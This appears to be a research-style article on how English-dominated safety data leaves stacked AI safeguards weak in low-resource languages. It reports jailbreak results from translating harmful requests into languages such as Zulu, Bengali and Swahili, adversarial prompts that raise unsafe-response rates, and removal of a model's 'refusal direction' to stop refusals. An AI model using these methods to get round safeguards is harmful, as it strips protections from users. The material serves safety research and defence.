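# English-dominated safety data and the languages that stacked AI safeguards miss together

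## What are stacked safeguards, and how much of their data is English?

Large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can help with harmful tasks as well as useful ones, so developers use several safeguards. They train the model to decline harmful requests, run separate classifiers on users' messages and the model's answers, and test the result before release. Each safeguard misses a few harmful requests, and stacking them is meant to let one catch what another misses.

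That reasoning works only if the layers fail on different requests, and language is a reason to doubt that they do. Most of the public data behind refusal training, classifiers and safety tests is in English. Every layer could therefore be at its weakest on a request in Swahili or a mix of Swahili and English. The remaining protection depends on how much each layer weakens outside English and how often the layers miss the same request.

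### One request and the layers it meets

Suppose someone asks a chatbot for a note that will frighten a neighbour into moving away. On Azure OpenAI, through which Microsoft sells access to OpenAI's models, an *input classifier* checks the request. According to Microsoft's *Content filtering overview*, classification models check both the user's prompt and the model's answer for hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm, and rate each category on a four-step scale from safe to high. Microsoft counts intimidation as violence. If the rating reaches the filtering threshold, the user gets an error instead of an answer.

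If the classifier lets the prompt through, the model may still decline because of *refusal training*, in which developers show it harmful requests with suitable refusals, or pairs of answers with the safer one marked, until it tends to decline similar requests. If the model writes the note anyway, an *output classifier* checks the text. If the classifier flags it, Azure withholds the text or cuts it off if it is already streaming to the user. When the filtering system is down or too slow, Azure completes the request without it, leaving the model's own refusal as the only layer.

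Before release, testers evaluate the model by sending it hundreds or thousands of harmful prompts and recording the *unsafe response rate*, the share that draw a harmful answer. Developers use the results to find where the other layers need work, but the evaluation itself doesn't block anything. If all the test prompts are in English, developers can release the product without noticing a weakness in Swahili.

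Researchers call a separate classifier like the one described above a *guard model*. It labels a prompt or a response as safe or unsafe, and should label "How do I sharpen a kitchen knife?" as safe. An *LLM judge* is a language model that grades another model's response during an evaluation, for instance by checking whether a reply about knife care contains anything dangerous. The same model can do both jobs.

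### Where the layers get their data

One example is WildGuard, an open guard model trained on a single dataset for three tasks: spotting harmful prompts, spotting harmful responses, and telling whether a response is a refusal (*WildGuard*, 2024). A company could use it at the input, at the output and in the evaluation. The Allen Institute for AI used it to evaluate its open model Olmo 3. One of the safety tests in *Olmo 3* (2025) was WildGuard-Test, a set of 1,725 items from the WildGuard project, and the institute used the WildGuard classifier to identify which of Olmo's answers counted as refusals. The test and the grader therefore came from the same project and shared a language, since *Evaluating Multilingual Safety Benchmarks for Low-Resource Languages in the Majority World* (Mustafa and Wu, 2026) lists WildGuard as English-only.

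Refusal training draws on related sources. *Safety Mid-Training* (2026) assembled 10,000 training examples, half of them about safety. WildJailbreak supplied the prompts for 33% of the total and PKU-SafeRLHF for 17%, and language models wrote the answers. PKU-SafeRLHF consists of English preference pairs, according to *MPO* (2025), which presents a method for multilingual safety training. WildJailbreak and WildGuard's training data both drew on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* (2026) acknowledges that this overlap is a problem for anyone who trains on one and tests on the other.

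Safeguards that work in quite different ways can be trained on the same examples. A safety probe, for instance, is a small classifier that uses the numbers a model computes internally while processing a prompt, rather than the prompt's text. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026) lists 69,454 harmful requests from public red-team sets, which are collections of prompts meant to provoke bad answers. About 77% of them come from WildJailbreak and WildGuard's dataset, and PKU-SafeRLHF is also among the sources. A layer's design affects what it learns from its examples, but if the data has no labelled requests in Hausa, the layer has to generalise from English, as do the other layers in the stack.

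Safety datasets often reuse content from older datasets, and this became more common in 2024. *SafetyPrompts* (Röttger, Pernisi and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 144 open safety datasets that appeared between June 2018 and December 2024. Of the 59 from 2024, 34 took some or all of their content from older datasets, compared with 10 of the 43 from 2023.

It is less certain how much harm the overlap does. *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* tested its detector on 412 WildJailbreak prompts that shared little wording with WildGuard's training set and used attack strategies absent from it. The detector's score fell only modestly, so familiarity with the source was not the main reason for its success. This is reassuring about new phrasings and attack strategies, but the paper did not select prompts by language, and a detector that handles unfamiliar English may still do badly on Yoruba.

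Commercial filters seem to cover somewhat more languages. Microsoft trains and tests its text filters for the four harm categories on English, German, Japanese, Spanish, French, Italian, Portuguese and Chinese, and warns that accuracy may vary in other languages. The list includes no African or South Asian language. Because the same filtering system checks both prompts and answers, both checks in a Tamil conversation run in a language outside the tested set.

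A layer's *miss rate* is the share of harmful items it lets through, and a stack's *joint miss rate* is the share that every layer lets through. If three hypothetical layers each miss 10% of harmful requests and their misses are independent, the joint miss rate is 0.1%. If they all miss the same requests, the joint miss rate is 10%, and the second and third layers add nothing. A *shared blind spot* is a class of inputs that several layers miss for the same reason, which pushes the stack towards the second case.

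### The languages and habits of writing at issue

A *low-resource language*, such as Swahili, Javanese or Twi, has little digital text and little labelled data. The label depends little on the number of speakers. Researchers commonly apply it to Bengali, which has roughly 230 million native speakers. Mustafa and Wu reasonably object that the term combines three shortages that do not always occur together: a lack of training text, of benchmarks made for the language, and of institutions and annotators who could make them. Of the 27 safety benchmarks in their review, seven mainly targeted low-resource languages.

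*Code-switching* means using two or more languages within one message. A Hindi speaker might write to a colleague, "Kal meeting hai, please time par aana" (there's a meeting tomorrow, please come on time). The Hindi words are also *romanised text*, meaning they are written in Latin letters instead of the language's usual script. Arabizi, a romanised form of Arabic, uses digits for sounds that Latin letters lack, as in "saba7 el 5eir" (good morning). People write this way every day without any intention of evading a filter.

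Mustafa and Wu gave 18 of the 27 safety benchmarks a zero for coverage of dialect and code-switching. The exact count deserves some caution, since a second rater agreed only weakly with the first on this feature, and they then tightened their definitions and rescored. Even so, it scored lowest of the nine features they examined.

*Label projection* is a quick way to get labelled data in a new language. A researcher translates a labelled English example and keeps the label. If "How do I bake bread?" is labelled "safe" in English, its Swahili translation, "Ninawezaje kuoka mkate?", gets the same label, even though no Swahili speaker has looked at it. *MPO* did something similar when it ran 100 examples from PKU-SafeRLHF through Google Translate to compare how strongly models preferred the safe answer in each language. Projection assumes that translation changes neither an example's meaning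 nor how harmful it is.

### Counting the gap

*The State of Multilingual LLM Safety Research* (Yong, Ermis and colleagues, 2025) provides the most direct measurement of English dominance in safety research. It reviews nearly 300 papers from 2020 to 2024 from the conferences and workshops of the Association for Computational Linguistics, the main professional body for language technology. The researchers searched abstracts for the words "safe" and "safety" and recorded which languages each paper studied. The gap between the number of English-only papers and the number on other languages grew from 5 papers in 2020 to 83 in 2024.

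The gap widened mainly because the whole field grew. English's share of the papers stayed roughly flat over those five years, so other languages did not catch up even as interest in AI safety grew rapidly.

Yong and colleagues also found that 50.6% of the English-only papers did not name the language they studied. When a paper reports a guard model's accuracy without naming a language, readers may assume the figure applies to other languages, even though it was measured only in English. The survey's keyword search will miss papers that discuss toxicity or jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's safeguards) without using the word "safety". Papers are also only an indirect measure of the data that goes into products.

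Counts of datasets are more direct evidence about that data, and they also show that English dominates. In the review by Röttger and colleagues, 113 of the 144 datasets (78.5%) were only in English. Ten were only in Chinese, and Arabic, Swedish, Hindi, Korean and French had one dataset each. The remaining 16 combined English with other languages. One machine-translated dataset covered 106 languages, while the other 143 datasets together covered 31.

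Multilingual safety research also favors languages with plenty of data. In *Safety of Large Language Models Beyond English*, Krasnodębska, Dziewulska and colleagues (2026) reviewed 43 studies and sorted the languages in their datasets into six classes by digital resources. Nearly 90% of the datasets included at least one language from the richest class, and 7.7% included one from the poorest, whose languages have virtually no usable data. Beyond English, the datasets most often covered Chinese, French and Italian.

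The most recent of these reviews is *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages*, by Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues (2026). They began with about 1,500 records from three academic databases, removed duplicates and cut the rest to 242 with a keyword filter. They then used Claude Sonnet 4.5, a language model, to screen those down to 70, checked its rejections, found nothing useful among them, and settled on 50 studies. Because they left out work on English alone, their review cannot show whether English's share has changed since 2024. They found that the newer multilingual work relies mostly on English data at every stage, from the text that models first learn from, through safety training, to evaluation, and that translation is still the main way of making datasets.

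African languages fare worst in the review, which names three benchmarks for them. One tests refusals in Yoruba, Hausa, Igbo and Igala, another tests models against African safety policies, and the third mostly tests truthfulness. The review covers only studies published in English, so it may omit local work, though only a large number of missing studies would change this finding.

These counts cover only public material. The large developers also have private training data that outsiders can't count. The closest thing to an insider account is *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body (CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear). According to the brief, safety training is rarely done in languages other than English, and when it is, it covers only a handful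 of high-resource ones. The Forum gives no figures, but it has little reason to understate its members' coverage. The brief also says it is unclear whether weaker safety outside English comes from the model, the classifiers around it, or both.

### Three meanings of "English-dominated"

So far "English" has meant the language of the text. It can also describe the culture whose harms a dataset lists, or the people or models that label it. A dataset written entirely in Swahili can still be English-dominated in both of these ways.

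Every safety dataset starts from some list of harms, and most lists come from Western companies and regulators. Mustafa and Wu point out that PolyGuard, a guard model for 17 languages, applies one such list to all of them. CultureGuard, another multilingual dataset, replaces details, such as the American social security number with India's Aadhaar number, but keeps the original categories. IndoSafety, a benchmark for Indonesia, defines seven local categories, including regional separatism and misrepresentation of Pancasila, the country's founding philosophy. Even a perfect translation of an English test set would contain no prompts from these categories. For this reason, the Frontier Model Forum treats multilingual and multicultural weaknesses as separate problems and recommends testing for each alone and for both together.

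Labels are the least visible of the three. Of the 43 studies that Krasnodębska and colleagues reviewed, 23 used language models as judges, and some used existing safety classifiers to sort translated prompts. If a classifier or judge learned what "unsafe" means from English examples, it applies that English-based standard to a Swahili sentence, no matter who wrote it. Local human labellers are the obvious alternative, but they are expensive. More than 20 institutions helped build AfriHate, a hate-speech dataset of about 75,000 items in 15 African languages, labelled by native speakers. A dataset written by native speakers may still represent some speakers' judgement more than others'. AraSafe collected 12,000 prompts from 110 native Arabic speakers in eight countries, but about two-thirds of the contributors came from Egypt.

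## Does refusal training still fail when a harmful request is translated?

Translating a plain harmful request into a low-resource language now achieves little against most of the commercial models that researchers have tested. It still works on many open models, which anyone can download and run. The most quoted figures come from two OpenAI models from 2023, so they don't apply to either group.

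### The 2023 results

In *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4*, Yong, Menghini and Bach (2023) used Google Translate to translate AdvBench, an English set of 520 harmful instructions, into 12 languages. They sent every version to GPT-4, translated the answers back into English, and sorted them by hand into harmful answers, refusals and unclear replies. In English, GPT-4 gave a harmful answer to just under 1% of the instructions. With four low-resource languages (Zulu, Scots Gaelic, Hmong and Guarani), the rate was 79%.

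The 79% is the share of instructions that worked in at least one of the four languages, while the English figure comes from a single try. The success rates for each language were 53% for Zulu, 43% for Scots Gaelic, 29% for Hmong and 16% for Guarani, an average of 35%. The 79% is the right number for an attacker who can try all four languages, but someone who writes only in Zulu would have succeeded 53% of the time.

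Attack success rates were lower in Hmong and Guarani because about two-thirds of GPT-4's replies in each were unclear, not because it was better at refusing. Often it only named the language or translated the instruction. It refused just 5% of the Hmong instructions. Attacks succeeded much less often in languages with more data: 13% of the time in Bengali, 10% in Thai, 2% in Ukrainian, and under 1% in Italian.

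*Multilingual Jailbreak Challenges in Large Language Models* (Deng, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) used human translators instead. Its test set, MultiJail, has 315 English prompts, 15 from OpenAI's report on GPT-4 and 300 from a collection of Anthropic's red-team conversations. Native speakers translated them all into nine languages, and other native speakers checked a sample. The researchers grouped the languages by their share of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that supplies much of models' training text. Chinese, Italian and Vietnamese each make up more than 1% of the archive and count as high-resource. Arabic, Korean and Thai each make up between 0.1% and 1%, and Bengali, Swahili and Javanese each make up less than 0.1%.

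They tested GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, the model then behind the free version of ChatGPT. In English, both gave unsafe responses to fewer than 1% of the prompts. In the three low-resource languages, the average was 14.9% for GPT-3.5 and 10.2% for GPT-4. Bengali was the worst case they singled out, at 28.3% for GPT-3.5 and 12.7% for GPT-4. GPT-4's Bengali rate is close to the 13% from AdvBench, and because the two tests used different prompts, translations and grading, the agreement makes both numbers more credible.

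Deng and colleagues then added a well-known English jailbreak text to each prompt. GPT-4's unsafe response rate rose to 28% in English and to an average of 41% in the other nine languages. For GPT-3.5, the rates were 72% and 81%. A language's resource level mattered much less than it had for plain requests, and the researchers suspected that the jailbreak text was the main influence on the models' responses. Later studies also found quite different results for plain requests and adversarial prompts.

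Both papers tested the June 2023 version of GPT-4, which OpenAI has long since replaced. Lucas, Irikefe and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Dual Curse of Multilingual AI Requires Socio-Technical Guardrails*, still present GPT-4's near-80% rate as a current vulnerability. They also open by claiming that GPT-5 writes ethnic slurs in Javanese that it refuses to write in English, but they cite a 2024 study that, by their own later account, tested GPT-4.

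### Plain requests and adversarial prompts

In *Do Methods to Jailbreak and Defend LLMs Generalize Across Languages?*, Atil, Passonneau and Morstatter (2025) tested six newer models in ten languages. They used AdvBench and 200 plain requests from HarmBench, another English set of harmful prompts, and repeated both tests with two published jailbreak methods. GPT-4o graded the responses. Native speakers checked 100 responses in each language except Swahili, for which the team had not yet found an annotator.

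The table gives the unsafe response rates on HarmBench for English and Bengali. The right-hand columns show the effect of one of the jailbreaks, a prompt that earlier researchers had tuned against GPT-4o.

| Model | English, plain | Bengali, plain | English, jailbreak | Bengali, jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 4.0% | 8.0% | 15.0% | 82.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6.0% | 1.5% | 0.0% | 13.0% |
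| Qwen2.5 7B | 11.5% | 44.5% | 99.0% | 85.5% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 2.0% | 15.5% | 99.5% | 88.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.0% | 54.0% | 94.5% | 72.5% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 13.5% | 38.0% | 47.5% | 87.5% |

On plain requests, the two commercial models had low rates of unsafe responses in all ten languages. GPT-4o's rate ranged from 3% to 8% and Claude Sonnet 4's from 1.5% to 6%. Sonnet's rate was highest in English and Swahili, but with 200 requests per language, its range is only 3 to 12 unsafe responses, too small a difference to rank the languages. On the larger AdvBench set, GPT-4o gave unsafe responses to fewer than 1% of requests in every language. Its Bengali rate was 0.8%, compared with GPT-4's 13% two years earlier.

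The open models failed much more often in some languages than in English. Llama 3.1 8B's failure rate rose from 6% in English to 54% in Bengali, and the larger Llama model's reached 49.5% in Telugu. Larger models were not reliably safer. The larger Qwen model was much safer than the smaller one in Bengali but worse in Swahili, where it failed 39.5% of the time against 17%. Perhaps it understood enough Swahili to answer requests that the smaller model garbled, but the Swahili labels were also the ones that no native speaker had checked.

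Adversarial prompts changed how the languages ranked by rate of unsafe responses. Atil and colleagues conclude that high-resource languages become relatively more vulnerable under attack, and the results for the two Qwen models and the small Llama model match that conclusion. Part of the pattern may be an artefact of reporting only unsafe responses, since an incoherent Bengali answer to a complicated prompt lowers the rate just as a refusal does.

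GPT-4o does not fit the description. The jailbreak raised its rate of unsafe responses to 15% in English and 82% in Bengali, so a test with plain requests would have missed almost all of the problem. Sonnet 4 resisted the same jailbreak completely in English but gave unsafe responses to 47.5% of the requests in Swahili, 45% in Chinese and 44% in Turkish. Data in Chinese is plentiful, so scarcity cannot fully explain these failures. Sonnet seems to have learned to recognise this kind of attack in English, with only patchy transfer to other languages.

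### Separating the model, the prompt and the language

A raw unsafe response rate can't show why a model failed. A high rate in Javanese might reflect a weak model, a language in which every model does badly, or a few prompts that cause failures only in Javanese. Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, tried to separate these causes with item response theory, a method from exam design. Exam boards use it to estimate students' ability and questions' difficulty from the same set of answers. Here the models are the students, the harmful prompts are the questions, and a safe response counts as a correct answer.

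The Stanford team ran MultiJail on 16 models from the GPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek families. They ran most models at several settings for how random the output is, which gave 61 configurations, and sent each prompt ten times. That produced 1.9 million responses, which GPT-5.2 graded. The team then fitted this equation for the probability that model j responds safely to prompt i in language L:

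P(safe) = σ( αᵢ [ (θⱼ + δⱼₗ) − (βᵢ + γₗ + τᵢₗ) ] )

The function σ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1, with zero becoming 50%. The other terms are:

- θ, the model's basic robustness, meaning how reliably it responds safely to harmful requests
- δ, the amount by which that model is more or less robust in language L than in English
- β, the hardness of the prompt in English, which is high for a request that many models answer
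- γ, the extra difficulty that language L adds to every prompt for every model
- τ, the prompt-by-language gap, or the extra difficulty of this prompt in this language once the other terms have done their work
- α, how sharply the prompt separates robust models from weak ones

Suppose a model has a robustness of 1, a prompt has a hardness of 0, and α is 2. In English, the model responds safely with probability σ(2), or 88%. If Javanese adds a general difficulty of 0.3, the probability falls to σ(1.4), or 80%. If this prompt has a further gap of 0.5 in Javanese, it falls to σ(0.4), or 60%. More safety training in Javanese might address the first drop, but the second requires someone to examine the prompt.

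Raising a language's general difficulty and lowering all its prompt gaps by the same amount leaves the equation's predictions unchanged, so Zhang and colleagues could not separate the two from the data alone. They therefore picked 40 anchor prompts that seemed to behave alike in all ten languages and held their gaps close to zero. They also used a statistical assumption that pulls most other gaps towards zero unless the data clearly supports them.

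In simulations, this worked well when the gaps ran in both directions. It failed when half the prompts had gaps and every gap made the prompt harder outside English, choosing faulty anchors 60% of the time, which is worse than picking at random. When half the prompts had gaps in a mixture like the one the team had estimated from the real data, it chose faulty anchors 27% of the time. This is a reason for some caution about the individual estimates. The study's most surprising result doesn't depend on them, because it also appears in the raw rates.

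Of the 61 configurations, 22 were least safe in English: all 16 of Grok's, all four of DeepSeek's and two of Claude's five. Several configurations can be the same model at different settings, so this count overstates the number of models affected. When the team kept one configuration per model, 6 of 16 were least safe in English.

Grok had the largest reversal, with an unsafe response rate of 22.0% in English and 12.3% in Bengali. In the Grok versions that answer without step-by-step reasoning, the rates were 35.4% and 18.8%. DeepSeek's overall rate was only about 3%, so the differences behind its reversal were small. The GPT models often followed the older pattern, with their highest rates in Swahili or Javanese, but no GPT configuration exceeded 6.6% overall. Even in Bengali, its safest language, Grok gave unsafe responses about twice as often as the least safe GPT configuration did across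 all ten languages.

Language alone was a poor predictor of whether a response was safe. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect prediction, it scored 0.53. The equation without the prompt-by-language gap scored 0.89, and adding the gap raised this to 0.94. For these mostly smaller commercial models, safety therefore depends far more on which model receives which request than on the request's language.

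Low-resource languages still stood out. Excluding the anchor prompts, 44% of prompts in Javanese and 34% in Swahili were harder than in English even after adjusting for each language's general difficulty, compared with 17% to 27% in the other seven languages. In low-resource languages, models also more often refused a prompt on one try and answered it on another, so a test that sends each prompt once may record a refusal where a second try would have produced a harmful answer.

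### Is the English reversal real?

Grok might look safer in Bengali because it understands Bengali less well. To check, Zhang and colleagues had a cheaper model flag responses that showed Grok had failed to understand the language. It flagged only 2.2%. Excluding those responses and the few that the service itself had blocked, the rate was 22.3% in English, 16.1% in Javanese, 15.0% in Swahili and 12.5% in Bengali.

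The audit was lenient. It counted almost any engagement with the prompt's content as understanding, so a model that half understood a request and gave a harmless answer would have passed. But the team also read 300 prompts and responses from the configurations that were least safe in English. They found detailed help in English and short refusals in the low-resource languages, and a confused model doesn't usually refuse clearly.

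Using English as the baseline in the equation made little difference either. When the team refitted the equation with each of the other nine languages as the baseline, English remained the least safe language for 19 to 22 configurations.

A stronger objection is that MultiJail's prompts were written in English, and slang or manipulative phrasing may lose its force in translation. Models would then look less safe in English because the English prompts were the most effective. Zhang and colleagues reply that this would affect all models alike, whereas the reversal is concentrated in certain model families. They also found the reversal in 22 of 53 configurations on XSafety, a different multilingual test set, and measures of translation quality explained only about 1% of the variation in the prompt-by-language gap.

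The difference between families is a fair argument that the prompts can't be the whole explanation. XSafety is weaker support, because its prompts also began in English. Eight fewer Grok configurations and eight more GPT configurations reversed there, which is some evidence against the idea that the reversal is a fixed trait of particular families. Translation scores are also only a partial check, because they measure whether the meaning survived, and a manipulative prompt can keep its meaning while becoming less persuasive.

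Lee, Maurya and colleagues (2026), from Scale AI and the Korea AI Safety Institute, tested this more directly for Korean in *ROK-FORTRESS*. Native Korean speakers translated 1,235 adversarial tasks about weapons, political violence, crime and sensitive information. Panels of language models then scored how much harmful content each response contained on a 100-point scale, weighting dangerous details more heavily. Across 14 models, harm scores were about 10 points lower in Korean than in English.

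The researchers then removed the jailbreak wording and made the same requests directly. Open models became less safe in Korean than in English, so their apparent advantage in Korean had come from jailbreak wording that was written in English and worked less well in translation. Commercial models remained slightly safer in Korean, so the reversal seems to be partly real for them. Korean has far more data than Swahili or Javanese, and the result may not carry over to those languages.

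Nobody has yet explained the part that remains. Zhang and colleagues suggest that developers may balance helpfulness and caution differently. A developer that wants a more permissive assistant might loosen its refusals mainly in English, where most of its training examples are, but the study did not test that idea.

### What developers publish

Outside researchers usually test a model through its developer's service, which may block some requests before the model sees them, but developers can test the model alone. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, a general-access model from September 2026, reports results from tests run without the extra classifiers and monitoring that protect the released product, so these results are a fairly clean measure of refusal training.

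Anthropic sent the model harmful requests across 16 policy areas in Arabic, English, French, Hindi, Korean, Mandarin Chinese and Russian. Its responses were harmless 94.67% of the time with no additional instructions, and 99.53% of the time with the standing instructions it receives on Anthropic's own chat site. A company that builds its own product on the bare model doesn't get that benefit automatically.

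Both figures pool all seven languages. If each language has the same number of prompts, a drop of 10 percentage points in one would lower the pooled figure by only 1.4 points. *Section 8*, an outside summary of the appendix to Anthropic's card for the earlier model Claude Mythos Preview, mentions minimal differences between seven tested languages. That is reassuring for languages such as Arabic but gives no information about Swahili, Bengali or Javanese, which are not among the seven in the Fable test.

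The 2026 test covers more languages than the equivalent tests for Anthropic's *Claude 4.1 System Card*, an abridged report on a 2025 model, which the company ran only in English. But it still omits the languages with the worst results in 2023. Developers evidently don't consider the problem solved, since in July 2026 the Frontier Model Forum listed translation into low-resource languages as a distinct way of getting past safeguards.

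### Where the gap remains

For plain requests, the gap between English and other languages is now usually small in commercial models. Marx and Dunaiski (2026) found in *Multilingual Jailbreaking of LLMs Using Low-Resource Languages* that single requests translated into four African languages were mostly ineffective against these models. This agrees with the low rates for GPT-4o and Sonnet 4 on HarmBench. Zhang and colleagues found that the GPT and Claude families were still less safe on average outside English, although no Claude configuration had an overall unsafe response rate above 4.4%.

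In a broader comparison, the drop in safety outside English varied by model. *AIR-BENCH Live* (2026) scores each model's safety from 0 to 1, first on 670 English prompts and then on the full set of 2,680 prompts in four languages. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 1.00 on both. Gemini 2.5 Flash had the largest drop, from 0.65 to 0.53. Because the full set includes the English prompts, Gemini must have averaged about 0.49 in the other three languages. By the same calculation, the open model Llama 3 8B fell from 0.61 in English to about 0.50 in the other languages.

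These scores don't divide neatly between commercial and open models. Gemini 2.5 Flash is commercial, while the open Llama 3.3 70B scored the same on both sets. Two DeepSeek models were slightly safer on the multilingual set, consistent with the Stanford study, where they were less safe in English. Grok 4.3 scored 0.72 on both sets, so it wasn't less safe in English here, as earlier Grok models had been.

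The clearest evidence that a gap remains comes from older and smaller open models. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (2026) measured responses to harmful and harmless requests separately in models from the Qwen, Gemma and Llama families. The models refused fewer harmful requests in lower-resource languages, but often still answered harmless ones. Confusion alone probably doesn't explain this, because it should have worsened their answers to harmless requests too. A Telugu chatbot built on such a model may be useful but refuse far fewer harmful requests than it would in English.

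For commercial models, the main doubt is whether refusals hold up against adversarial prompts. GPT-4o's failure rate on harmful requests in Bengali was 8%, which looked acceptable, but a jailbreak raised it to 82%. A newer model could do well on plain Bengali requests and still have the same weakness, and tests in seven well-resourced languages can't rule that out.

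## Why does safety learned in English reach some languages and not others?

When a model refuses a harmful request in English but answers it in Telugu, it may have failed to detect the harm in Telugu, or detected it and still not refused. The answer looks the same either way, so researchers look for the difference in the numbers the model computes before it replies. Their results mostly favour the second explanation, but they come from small open models and are less clear for the languages with the least data.

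### The refusal direction

A language model processes text in a series of layers. At each layer it holds a long list of numbers, its internal state, for every word or piece of a word. To find the *refusal direction*, researchers run a set of harmful prompts and a set of harmless ones through the model, record the state at the same point each time, average each set and subtract:

r = (average state on harmful prompts) − (average state on harmless prompts)

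Suppose the state had only two numbers. If harmful prompts average (5, 2) and harmless prompts average (1, 2), the refusal direction is the difference, (4, 0). Only the first number separates the two sets, so a new prompt with a high first number resembles the harmful ones.

The direction also affects whether the model refuses. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) reports experiments in English on chat models that refused nearly all harmful requests. Removing the direction from the models' internal states largely stopped the refusals, and adding it made the models refuse harmless requests.

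Another language can share the English direction in two senses, and one can hold without the other. In the first, the language's own harmful-minus-harmless difference points the same way as the English one. Researchers measure this with cosine similarity, where 1 means the same direction, 0 means unrelated and −1 means opposite. In the second, the English direction controls refusals in that language, so removing it stops the model from refusing and adding it makes the model refuse.

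### Broad transfer across 14 languages

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, built PolyRefuse by translating harmful and harmless English prompts into 13 other languages with Google Translate. They then removed the English refusal direction from several open models and measured the *compliance rate*, the share of harmful prompts that a model does not refuse. This rate rose substantially in every language where the models had been safe before.

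Directions from German, Chinese and Thai worked about as well as the English one. Removing any of them raised compliance to around 90% or more in the other safe languages. Adding a direction lowered compliance, and in Gemma 2 9B the English direction cut it to zero in most languages.

Yoruba was the exception. Without intervention, Gemma complied with 57% of harmful Yoruba prompts, and adding the English direction only reduced this to 28%. Yoruba was also the only clearly low-resource language in the set, and Wang and colleagues warn that their findings may not extend to languages with extremely little data.

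Even if languages share a refusal direction, translated harmful requests can get past it easily. Wang and colleagues attribute this to harmful and harmless prompts lying closer together inside the model in languages other than English, which weakens the refusal signal. They measured the separation with a silhouette score, which is higher when two groups form distinct clusters. In Llama 3.1 8B, the score was 0.50 in English and 0.22 in German.

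The researchers' own Yoruba figures fit this explanation badly. Yoruba scored 0.32 in Llama, better than German, yet the model complied with 83% of harmful prompts in Yoruba and 3.5% in German. The researchers say the harmful Yoruba prompts cluster tightly, which raises the score even though they are not well separated from the harmless ones. That may be right, but then the score can't explain why safety training fails in Yoruba and not in German.

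### Weak transfer in four African languages

Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*, reached a much more pessimistic conclusion from Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili. Their main measure is the *retained component*, the percentage of the English refusal direction that reappears in another language's harmful-minus-harmless difference:

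retained component = (r_English · r_other) ÷ (r_English · r_English) × 100

The dot means multiplying the matching numbers in two lists and adding the results. In the two-number example, the English direction is (4, 0). If the Swahili difference is (1, 3), the top of the fraction is 4 × 1 + 0 × 3 = 4 and the bottom is 4 × 4 = 16, which gives 25%. The 3 adds nothing because the second number in the English direction is 0.

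For Swahili in Llama 3.1 8B, the real values are 4.73 and 17.32, so the retained component is 27%. For Hausa in the same model, the values are −0.24 and 15.23, so the retained component is −1.6%. It is negative because harmful Hausa prompts scored slightly lower along the English direction than safe ones did.

The percentage depends on both the angle and the length of the difference. In Llama, Swahili's difference had a cosine similarity of 0.46 with the English one and was about 59% as long. Multiplying the two gives 27%. A low percentage can therefore mean that a language's difference points in another direction from English's, that its signal is weak, or both.

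The table shows the retained component for all 12 pairings, using literal translations.

| Language | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swahili | 27.3% | −7.4% | −1.1% |
| Twi | 5.8% | 3.7% | 8.6% |
| Amharic | −7.4% | 2.1% | −1.2% |
| Hausa | −1.6% | −0.6% | 1.0% |

Only Swahili in Llama exceeds 10%. But Swahili has the lowest figure in Mistral, so the figures must depend partly on the model and not only on a language's total supply of text.

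### Literal and localised prompts

The harmful prompts came from LoDNA, a dataset that Oppong and colleagues built to find out whether cultural wording causes the failures. They started from Do-Not-Answer, an English set of requests that a model should decline, and ran it through Google Translate. Native speakers corrected the translations to make the literal versions, then rewrote each one as people in their community might say it.

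The literal and localised versions differed from safe prompts in almost the same way, with cosine similarities between 0.95 and 0.996. Neither version had much in common with the English direction. Since even the literal translations transferred poorly, local idiom can't be the main cause of the weak transfer in this test.

The high similarity is weaker evidence that the models understand both versions alike, because some of the rewrites are tiny. In one Swahili pair, two requests for help opening a fake bank account differ only in the word for "fake", which changes from "bandia" to the more colloquial "feki". The calculation also subtracts the same average of safe prompts from both versions. If the safe prompts are very different from the harmful ones, the two results will point almost the same way whatever the wording, just as two houses on one street lie in almost the same direction from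 a distant city.

### Do the findings conflict?

Part of the disagreement comes from the choice of languages. *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (Ivanova, 2026) added Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik to PolyRefuse and tested them on Qwen2.5 14B. The model complied with 5% of harmful prompts in English, 25% in Belarusian, 88% in Bashkir and 92% in Tajik. The Belarusian refusal direction was similar to the English one, and removing it raised compliance in the other languages. The Bashkir and Tajik directions had no reliable effect, even on their own languages.

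Ivanova concludes that transfer is a matter of degree, which fits both earlier results. Wang and colleagues took their directions from languages in which the models already refused well, while Oppong and colleagues studied languages in which models mostly didn't. Ivanova's evidence comes from a single model. Ivanova is not a native speaker of the three languages tested and checked the machine translations through Russian, Turkish and Farsi, a check that was weakest for Bashkir.

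The two papers also measured different things. In Ivanova's test, the Bashkir difference had a cosine similarity of about −0.01 with English at the layer where she took the English direction, so its retained component there would be close to zero. Yet adding the English direction cut compliance in Bashkir from 88% to 41%. The English mechanism could still produce refusals, but harmful Bashkir prompts weren't activating it. Likewise, a low retained component in Hausa doesn't show that English refusal training is useless there.

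*Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* presents a harder conflict because it covers two of the same models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, and two of the same languages, Swahili and Amharic. The paper computes a direction from ten high-resource languages and uses it to score prompts in 13 others. In most languages, a randomly chosen harmful prompt had more than an 85% chance of scoring higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, compared with 50% for guessing.

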